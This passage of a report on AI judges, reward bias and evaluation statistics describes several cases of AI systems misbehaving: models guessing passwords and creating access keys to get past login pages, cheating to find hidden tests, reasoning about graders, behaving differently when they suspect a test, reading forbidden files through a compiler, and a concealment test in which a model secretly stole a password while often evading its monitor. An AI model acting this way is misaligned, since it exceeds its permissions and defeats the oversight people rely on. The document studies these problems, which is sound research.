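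Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse occurs when each model's output replaces the earlier data. When they kept the original data and added each model's output to it, collapse did not occur. Others dispute how general this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persisted even when the mixture included real data. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data is critical to preventing it.

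Keeping human data should also limit a judge's bias, as the rows with outside text in the calculation suggest, but only if the training uses that data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own new answers, so the penalty for moving away from the original model has to limit the bias instead.

Another remedy is to filter each model's output with a verifier, which may be a judge, before the next model learns from it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from 200,000 examples. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

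Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens when the verifier is biased. They proved a result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The verifier accepts examples that lie close enough to its own idea of the truth, and each round trains a new model on the accepted ones. After k rounds:

expected squared distance from the verifier's idea ≤ ρ²ᵏ × initial squared distance + sampling noise

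Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks towards zero. If the developer keeps increasing the number of examples, the noise vanishes too, and the model ends up exactly at the verifier's estimate of the truth.

Suppose the correct value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the first model's estimate is 7. If each round halves the model's distance from the verifier, the next four estimates are 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds and then grows towards 1. A developer who stopped checking after the second round would think the method worked perfectly. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same final value sooner.

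Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. With a strong verifier, quality improved quickly and then levelled off close to that of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier or declined. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds. The verifier in that test had access to the correct summaries, so the result shows the benefit of good filtering but not the effect of a biased judge.

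The verifier's bias holds steady in this theory, because the model stops changing once it matches the verifier. In the calculation with a constant bonus, the favoured feature keeps spreading until nearly every answer has it. The results differ because of what the judge rewards. For example, a judge that favours answers of about 300 words stops rewarding changes in length once answers reach that length, but one that always picks the longer of two answers keeps rewarding extra length for as long as training continues.

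## What has been observed across released models

Outsiders can seldom isolate a judge's effect on commercial models, because developers change many things between releases and publish only some of their measurements. But in a few cases, a developer has traced a recurring behavior in its released models back to the reward used in training.

### Goblins in OpenAI's models

In April 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per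 cent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

The creatures became more frequent still with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found where they clustered. ChatGPT's users could choose a personality for it, and the one called Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblins. Dividing each group's share of the goblins by its share of the answers gives the difference in rate:

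(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 78

On average, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. The instructions could explain part of this, because a model told to be playful will probably choose odder metaphors.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards given to reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those given to answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Differences between tasks cannot explain this, but the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which this reward was supposed to favour. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI does not report such a test. It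 also does not report how much higher the scores were.

The model could earn this reward only when it had the Nerdy instructions. Yet when OpenAI tracked the words during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. For example, if "goblin" first appeared once per 100 Nerdy answers and once per 7,800 other answers, doubling both rates would bring them to one per 50 and one per 3,900. The habit would have spread beyond the Nerdy personality, but most users still wouldn't notice it in other answers.

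The habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures could also spread through fine-tuning data that reused answers from reinforcement learning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were justified.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If the people who had used it then received ordinary answers, the withdrawal alone should have removed about two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and the company's data show a drop for GPT-5.4 at that point. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

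As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant to the request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions one user who still saw goblins after an update meant to curb them, but one user's report is too little evidence to judge the fix. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether filtering the data and training without the reward fixed the problem in later models.

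The case is good evidence that models inherit a bias in their reward. OpenAI found the preference in the reward, and saw the words increase during training and spread to answers that the reward never scored. It did not train a version of the model without the reward, so it cannot say how many of the goblin mentions the reward caused. It also acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

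The case provides less evidence about AI judges, because OpenAI does not reveal what produced the reward. A language model may well have produced it, since playfulness is hard to score with a fixed rule, but a reward model trained on people's preferences could have had the same bias. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

The models also mentioned goblins more often with each release, but a constant preference in the reward could have caused that, and GPT-5.5 was also trained on the fine-tuning examples. To show that the bias itself grew, OpenAI would have to show that the reward favoured goblins more strongly for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.1.

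OpenAI notes that the habit developed gradually, without the sudden drop in a test score that usually reveals a fault. People noticed it because "goblin" is a conspicuous word, and they could then count its uses with a text search. If the same reward had favoured a slightly more confident tone, they would have had no word to search for.

### Password guessing in Claude's training

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes a more serious habit with a similar origin. In part of their reinforcement learning, the models operated simulated computers through the screen. A small share of the tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password. A model that guessed a common one, such as "admin123", could complete the task and earn the reward. In more extreme cases, models created new access keys to get past the page.

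Staff noticed this early in the training run, while reading transcripts. They then built a test from simulated computers that had not shown the problem in training, and found that all Claude models in production tried to get past the login page in every trial. In about 20 per cent of trials, Mythos 5.1 also attempted what the card calls "more egregious" hacks. Anthropic checked all its training environments of this kind and found that about half rewarded hacking or made it possible. It removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them.

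Anthropic concludes that the habit spread from the faulty tasks to others. The 100 per cent rate in the tests is, on its own, weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the tests included no model trained without the faulty tasks, and any capable agent might try a few passwords when it has no other way to proceed. Because every model had the same rate, the results also do not show whether the habit grew between releases.

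As with the goblins, it is unclear whether a language model gave the reward, but models did play a part in missing the fault. Anthropic had tested its environments with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the hacks that newer models found. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving the procedure. The models that monitored training had trouble too, because it is often unclear whether an unusual action on a complex computer counts as cheating. Anthropic has since found that weaker models find more of the hacks when given much more computing time and better instructions.

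### Models that reason about their graders

A model can find a judge's flaw by chance, when one of its answers exploits it. A model that reasons about how its answer will be graded might find the flaw sooner, and might aim for what the judge rewards rather than what the user wants.

During the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts and decide whether the model had reasoned about a grader. It told Opus 4.8 to ignore cases where the prompt mentioned grading. In the longer half of the agentic coding tasks, where the model uses software tools over many steps, most transcripts already contained such reasoning when reinforcement learning began. The rate then stayed roughly constant, so this stage of training does not seem to have created the behavior. On tasks from 16 coding environments, chosen because the behavior was common there, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5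 showed it about equally often.

Grader awareness occurred at a rate of around 5 per cent at the end of training in the environments that teach honesty, harmlessness and similar conduct. Anthropic regards it as more worrying there than in coding, even at a lower rate, because a model might learn to behave well to satisfy its grader, which could undermine oversight.

Anthropic believes that most of the transcripts flagged for thinking about a grader involved no cheating. To count cheating separately, Opus 4.8 looked for episodes in which a model had sought answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward by doing so. In a large group of coding environments, this happened in about 0.06 per cent of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common, and Opus 4.8 flagged them in about 20 to 28 per cent of episodes,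 depending on the model.

Anthropic used one judge for all of these models, so a change of judge can't distort the comparison. But a newer model may cheat in ways that are harder for the same judge to detect, and its measured rate would fall even if it cheated just as often. Opus 4.8 is older than Mythos 5.1, so this could explain part of the improvement.

A model may also consider its grader without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one long conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had come to depend on it. The model behaved well and nobody mentioned a grader, but the tool described its internal state at one point as representing "a reward-model scoring example". This is a single example, and such descriptions can be wrong, but it suggests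 that counts based on written reasoning may underestimate how often models consider their graders.

### Transcripts labelled as Claude's

Anthropic relies on Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models, so it has tested whether Claude is more lenient when it believes it is reading Claude's work. It has tested for related biases since at least 2025, when its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* included a section on self-preference in decision tasks.

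Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, explains the current design. A small Claude model, from the Haiku class, produced a set of transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a task. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The researchers then asked the Claude model under test to score how safely the agent had behaved. They told it either that Claude had written the transcript or that another leading model had, and compared the scores:

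bias = average score with the Claude label − average score with the other label

Only the label changes, so differences in transcript quality cannot affect the result. The researchers ran four variants, and in some they reminded the judge in its instructions that it was itself Claude. The scores below are out of ten.

| Model acting as judge | Card | Leniency towards the Claude label |
|---|---|---|
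| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Measurable, especially after a reminder that it is Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Noticeable in 3 of 4 variants |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5.1 | Present, with no figure in the text |
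| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, significantly above zero |

The earlier card calls a bias of up to 0.2 points "very marginal", while the later card calls a bias of 0.1 points "clear" but low. "Clear" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test designs may also differ. Only some of the transcripts in the earlier test contained unacceptable behaviour, whereas the later card describes a test on transcripts that show it. A judge has more room to be lenient when a transcript contains bad behaviour, so including harmless transcripts could make the same bias look smaller.

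These differences make it unwise to read the figures as a trend, and the figures do not show a bias that grows with each model. Haiku 4.5 had the bias, and the Opus models that followed had very little. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, which implies that its direct predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, did not have a clear one.

A judge can pass this test and still favour Claude, because every transcript came from a Claude model, whatever the label said. If a judge recognises Claude's way of working and adds a point to every transcript, the extra point appears under both labels and the subtraction removes it. The subtraction also hides a shared blind spot. If a transcript deserves a 3 and the judge gives it an 8 under both labels, the measured bias is zero. Anthropic chose a model other than the judge as the author to keep the judge's ability to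 recognise its own text from influencing the result.

Models seem to be getting better at distinguishing imitated user messages from real ones. *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes an experiment in which models imitated user messages, then tried to distinguish transcripts containing those imitations from transcripts with real users. Mythos Preview did best, scoring 0.35 above chance, followed by Opus 4.6 at 0.19 and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.13. Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, at −0.01.

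This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for labels. Telling Haiku 4.5 that Claude was the author swayed it, but it could not spot its own imitations. Mythos Preview was hardly affected by the label and was the best at spotting its own imitations. The models were asked to look for their own text, so the experiment does not show that they do so while grading. It also tested whether they could tell their text from a person's, which may be easier than telling it from another model's. Still, if judges prefer their own answers because they recognize them, as some academic experiments suggest, tests based on labels will miss more of the problem as models improve.

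Outside evidence also suggests that labels matter little. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude graded randomly labelled programs across five levels of quality and six subject areas. It gave code labelled as Claude's about the same grades as code labelled as Codex's.

### Claude as the judge of new Claude models

These results matter because Claude's judgements support Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe faults that the company does not know about. One is experience with earlier models, two concern training, and the fourth is the alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour. The report also includes Claude's review of the report's reasoning.

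Claude models carry out much of these assessments. Mythos 5 judged the behavioural audit of its successor, Mythos 5.1, and reviewed the draft chapter. Opus 4.8 was the monitor in tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could hide what it was doing, and another Claude-based system searched the new model's internal activity for thoughts it had not put into words.

In the behavioural audit, Mythos 5 scored every transcript on every dimension that could apply. For example, a conversation about personal finance received a score for political propaganda. The average score therefore depends heavily on which scenarios were chosen, and Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

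If Mythos 5 gives all Claude models 0.1 points too much credit, the error cancels when Anthropic compares two of them. If it gives more credit to the models most like itself, the error remains, and Mythos 5.1 is probably more like it than Opus 5 is. Assuming that Mythos 5 judged all three models, the published ranking shows no obvious favouritism. Opus 5 did best on overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse, and Mythos 5 did worse than both. But without scores from people or from an unrelated model, nobody can tell whether the gaps should have been larger.

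Judges from different companies can apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its Claude graders with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. They differed most over Meta's Llama 4, which belongs to neither grader's family. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

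The Mythos 5.1 card lists seven possible blind spots of the audit:

- The simulated situations may not develop as real ones would.
- Flaws in the simulated computers may reveal that the situation is a test.
- The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks.
- It only approximates work among several AI agents.
- Most of the conversations are in English.
- It does not look for subtle changes in behaviour after a user has broken through the model's safeguards.
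- It has too few tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules.

All seven concern the situations that the audit creates, not the judge that scores them, although a realistic scenario is of little use if the judge does not recognise the bad behaviour in it. Anthropic does not present the list as complete, and it covers one kind of judge bias elsewhere in the card, with the label test. In its review of the draft, Mythos 5 also wrote that some rare but serious behaviours were thinly covered. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of tests could measure them well. The review ends by noting that Mythos 5 is a different model from the ones being assessed, without adding there that it is their closest relative.

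The concealment tests give some idea of how much a Claude judge can miss, because the researchers knew what the model had done. They gave Mythos 5.1 an ordinary job on a Linux computer and a harmful one to complete in secret, such as stealing a password, while Opus 4.8 looked for anything suspicious. They also searched for the instructions that would best help the model escape notice. With extended reasoning turned off, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful job in about half of its attempts, and did so without being caught in about 22 per cent of all attempts. Opus 4.8 therefore missed roughly two in five of the harmful jobs that succeeded.

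With extended reasoning turned on, the share of attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell to 13 per cent. Both figures were the highest for any model Anthropic had released. The model was instructed to deceive, so the figures do not show how often it would try to deceive anyone without being told to. They also do not show that Opus 4.8 missed these cases because it is related to Mythos 5.1. Testing that would require having a monitor of similar ability from another company watch the same attempts.

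In ordinary use, people usually check only the cases a judge flags. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 search 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts, or parts of them, that scored above a set threshold, and found such behaviour in one. This procedure catches the judge's false alarms but not what it missed in the other transcripts. Reading a random sample of those transcripts would reveal such misses.

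Searches by AI can also miss evidence before it reaches a judge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

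The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged, about 2 per cent. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about similar incidents, but less so about any that a Claude judge would regularly misread.

People outside Anthropic have found behavior that its own tests missed. A partner testing Fable 5.1 gave it access to a compiler, a program that turns code into software. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to access, and the partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic considers the incident minor. It is evidence of a gap in the audit's scenarios more than of a fault in the judge, because the judge, Mythos 5, had no transcript of this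 test to score.

The models' awareness of testing adds to the uncertainty. According to cheema, a judge found that private awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a perfect judge will score it higher than its behaviour outside tests deserves.

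METR reviewed Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not independently check how well Claude judges scored the transcripts. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that the company's feedback did not change its conclusions.

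## Checks from outside the family of models

A judge's bias reaches a later model in three steps. The judge has the bias, training rewards the answers that the judge overrates, and a successor learns from the trained model's answers or grades. A remedy that works at one step may do nothing at the others. For example, a developer who corrects a judge's benchmark score measures the model more accurately, but doesn't remove any bias the model has already learned from the judge.

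### Correcting a judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small number of human labels to correct a judge's average verdict. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few trusted measurements. Applied to a judge, the formula is:

corrected score = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled sample

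Suppose a judge passes 70 per cent of 10,000 answers from a model. The judge and a group of people grade another 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random. The judge passes 68 per cent of these and the people pass 60 per cent, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. The corrected score is 70 − 8 = 62 per cent.

The 8 points are a net figure. The judge passed 14 per cent of the sample that people failed, and failed 6 per cent that people passed, so it was wrong on 20 per cent. This determines how precise the correction is:

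standard error = √(variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ 10,000 + variance of the judge's errors ÷ 200)

The variance of the verdicts is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the variance of the errors is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936. The standard error is therefore 3.1 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 60 per cent with a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the standard error about as much as adding 43 human labels would. Having the judge grade a million answers would hardly reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of 200.

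*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 61.2 per cent with a standard error of 2.8 points, as precise as an estimate from nearly 300 human labels alone. With the weight tuned, a poor judge makes the method inefficient but doesn't make the estimate wrong. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds the condition that the judge's verdicts must not depend on the labels used to correct them. A developer who had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit those 200 answers would find too few errors among them and so correct too little.

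PPI improves the measurement of a model but does not help train one. In GRPO, subtracting 8 points from every answer's reward changes nothing, because the training program already subtracts the group's average. To correct the training signal, a developer has to know which answers the judge overrates, and that takes far more labels. If half of the 200 answers are long, the estimate of how much more the judge overrates long answers than short ones has a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 7,700 labels.

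The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If people wrongly pass 5 per cent of answers because the answers sound confident, the corrected score will be 5 points too high, however many labels the developer collects. The crowdworkers whose preference for evasive answers made Anthropic's early assistant evasive would have passed the same preference on through PPI.

### How many labels a judge can save

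In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much any correction of this kind can save. They first proved that, for pass-or-fail grading of randomly chosen answers, no unbiased method is more precise than the tuned version of PPI. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, that version can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

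Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the example above ρ² is 0.33, so the largest possible gain is 1.5.

Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The gain is then at most 2, so the judge saves at most half the labels.

Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 900. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. At best it rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones, so half the answers it rejects are right. That judge has a ρ² of 0.44 and a largest gain of 1.8. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but it would be worthless because it would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

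The theorem does not cover the earlier example, where the judge is right on 80 per cent of answers and the model on only 60, but a more general version does. Under that version, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, as this one does, can multiply the value of the labels by at most 4. The judge in the example multiplies it by much less than 4, so using a judge that is better than the model does not guarantee a large saving in labels.

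Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest gain for real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this gain stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, especially on MMLU. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the gain somewhat, but not above 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

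A developer's newest model is often better than any judge available to grade it. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed to measure the model with a given precision, for example from 2,000 to 1,000. A judge can save more labels on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because an older judge may still make fewer mistakes checking answers than the new model makes producing them.

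Skipping the correction can put models in the wrong order. A judge that is right on a share r of verdicts can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction, so two models' scores may have to differ by more than 2 × (1 − r) before their ranking is certain. At 85 per cent, the agreement figure that made GPT-4 popular as a judge, that threshold is 30 percentage points.

The judge can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a judge that uses its own answers as the key is right on 80 of 100. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, while model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so the judge gives it 95 instead of 85. Model B shares only 5, so it gets 85 instead of 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge always ranks the models backwards if every model gets right all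 the questions the judge gets right.

### Using old labels for a new model

Human labels would be cheaper if a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every later model. PPI does not allow this, because it needs labels for the new model's own answers. An older formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, seems to offer a way:

corrected score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

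Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. In the sample of 200, the judge passed 108 of the 120 answers that people passed (90 per cent) and failed 52 of the 80 that people failed (65 per cent). The corrected score is (0.70 + 0.65 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 63.6 per cent. Its standard error is about 5 points, which is larger than the error from using the human verdicts alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, PPI is always more precise than this correction.

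Reusing the judge's error rates for a successor model is also risky. Suppose the successor answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge marks only 45 per cent of them wrong. The judge then passes 83 per cent of the successor's answers. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives 87 per cent, which overstates the successor's accuracy by 7 points instead of 3.

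In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much these rates vary in practice. Two judges graded the answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave to MMLU-Pro questions. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge and subject | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
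|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 4 is related to the model it was grading, but Mistral Large had the same difficulty, so that relationship is probably not the main reason. In one case, applying one model's error rates to both models made the weaker model appear, with high confidence, to be the better one.

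Each new model therefore needs its own human labels. These are expensive, but because they don't depend on the previous judge, they prevent its grading errors from passing unnoticed to the next model.

### Retraining the judge on newer answers

A developer can also try to improve the judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges trained on answers from weaker, mostly older models graded answers from stronger ones. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42 to 50 per cent.

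The researchers paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model and asked the judge to pick the right one. They showed each pair in both orders and counted the judge as correct only if it picked the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. They trained one version of each judge on the weaker models' answers (the old judge) and another on the stronger models' answers (the retrained judge). The table gives the judges' accuracy on new mathematics questions after supervised fine-tuning combined with DPO.

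| Starting model | Old judge, weaker models' answers | Old judge, stronger models' answers | Retrained judge, stronger models' answers | Retrained judge, weaker models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

Across three training methods, the old judges lost between 0.9 and 6.2 points when they graded stronger models' answers instead of weaker models' answers. Outdated training doesn't explain all of that loss, because the stronger models' answers were harder to grade even before the same three models were trained as judges, when they lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points. The gain from retraining is better evidence of the effect of outdated training, since the old and retrained judges grade the same answers. That gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics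 and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. The retrained judges lost little on the weaker models' answers, and sometimes did better on them than the old judges.

Training the old judge a little further on newer answers was much less effective than full retraining. With DPO, further training gained 3.3 points for Llama, 0.0 for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral 24B, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 for full retraining. The paper's full results contradict its discussion, which treats the small gains from further training as a sign that it had almost caught up with full retraining.

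Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. They did up to 10 points worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen.

The mathematics judges each learned from 70,000 pairs labelled from an answer key. The method is hard to repeat for essays or advice, which have no such key. The labels stop the previous judge's verdicts from passing to the new judge. However, GPT-4o wrote the explanations that the judges also learned from, so they could still pick up its preferences, as small judges picked up GPT-4's preferences from its verdicts.

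### Changing how the judge works

Changing a judge's instructions costs much less than retraining it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reports experiments from 2025 that compared nine ways of reducing bias with five judges. The methods included having the judge reason step by step, giving it a rubric, and running each comparison in both orders. A "combined" method used all three and recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

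Soumik measured bias with pairs of answers that had the same content, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature being tested, minus the share in which it prefers the other version. For example, a judge that prefers the formatted version in 80 per cent of pairs, the plain one in 4 per cent and neither in the rest has a score of 0.76.

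| Judge | Format bias, plain instructions | Length bias, plain → combined | Agreement with people, plain → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 → +0.32 | 66.0% → 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 → +0.36 | 63.5% → 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 58.0% → 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 → +0.56 | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 → +0.28 | 65.0% → 65.7% |

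The combined method improved agreement with people on MT-Bench for four of the five judges, and the gains for Claude and Gemini Flash were too large to attribute to chance. But the same four judges became more favourable to long answers. A developer who chose a method by its agreement figure could therefore train a model on judgments with a stronger length bias. The length scores come from only 50 pairs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

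The largest bias was format bias, here meaning a preference for headings, lists and bold text over plain prose, and it remained large. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Under the combined method, it was 0.74 for Gemini Pro and 0.73 for Claude, slightly above Claude's original 0.68.

Running each comparison in both orders can make a judge less accurate. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4 to 62.3 per cent. When the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders, the method recorded a tie and discarded a correct verdict. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on this test, raising Claude's accuracy from 74.0 to 87.0 per cent.

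Soumik also recommends removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers. The judge still prefers certain formatting, but training can no longer reward it. A model also gets no credit for a list or table that helps the reader. Training can still reward a confident tone if the judge prefers one, because the tone is in the words themselves.

Two people who compared 30 of the format pairs chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time, while four of the AI judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The people agreed with each other on only 53 per cent of the pairs, so their labels would be a poor guide to the right verdict on any single pair.

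The combined method needs two calls to the judge. With Gemini Flash, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $10, and with Claude Sonnet 4 about $150. The method doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks, so the judge may still approve a mistake that it would make itself.

### Rewards from programs and proofs

For some tasks a developer can replace the judge with a program, such as one that compares a number with the correct answer, runs tests on code, or verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Such a program doesn't score an answer higher because a related model wrote it or because it sounds confident. Where the check covers everything that matters, no judge's bias can enter training.

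*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that AI agents that improve themselves need checks of this kind, which always give the same verdict on the same input. But these checks catch only the errors their specifications cover. If the tests omit the year 1900, a program with the wrong rule for leap years can pass every time. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The Claude models that guessed passwords in training would also have passed a check that tested only whether the task was complete.

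A habit can also spread when a program gives the rewards, even if the program doesn't detect the habit. If right answers happen to contain more lists than wrong ones, rewarding right answers will make lists more common.

Programs cannot measure whether a story is moving or advice is tactful. Developers could have a program check correctness and a judge score the rest, but the judge's share of the reward may then have more influence than its size suggests. Suppose a coding model gets 1 point for passing the tests and up to 0.1 for readable code, as scored by a judge. The model writes eight answers to an easy problem, and all of them pass. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The shared point cancels out, so the small differences in the judge's scores alone determine what the model learns. If the judge wrongly scores code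 with long comments as more readable, the model will learn from easy problems to write long comments.

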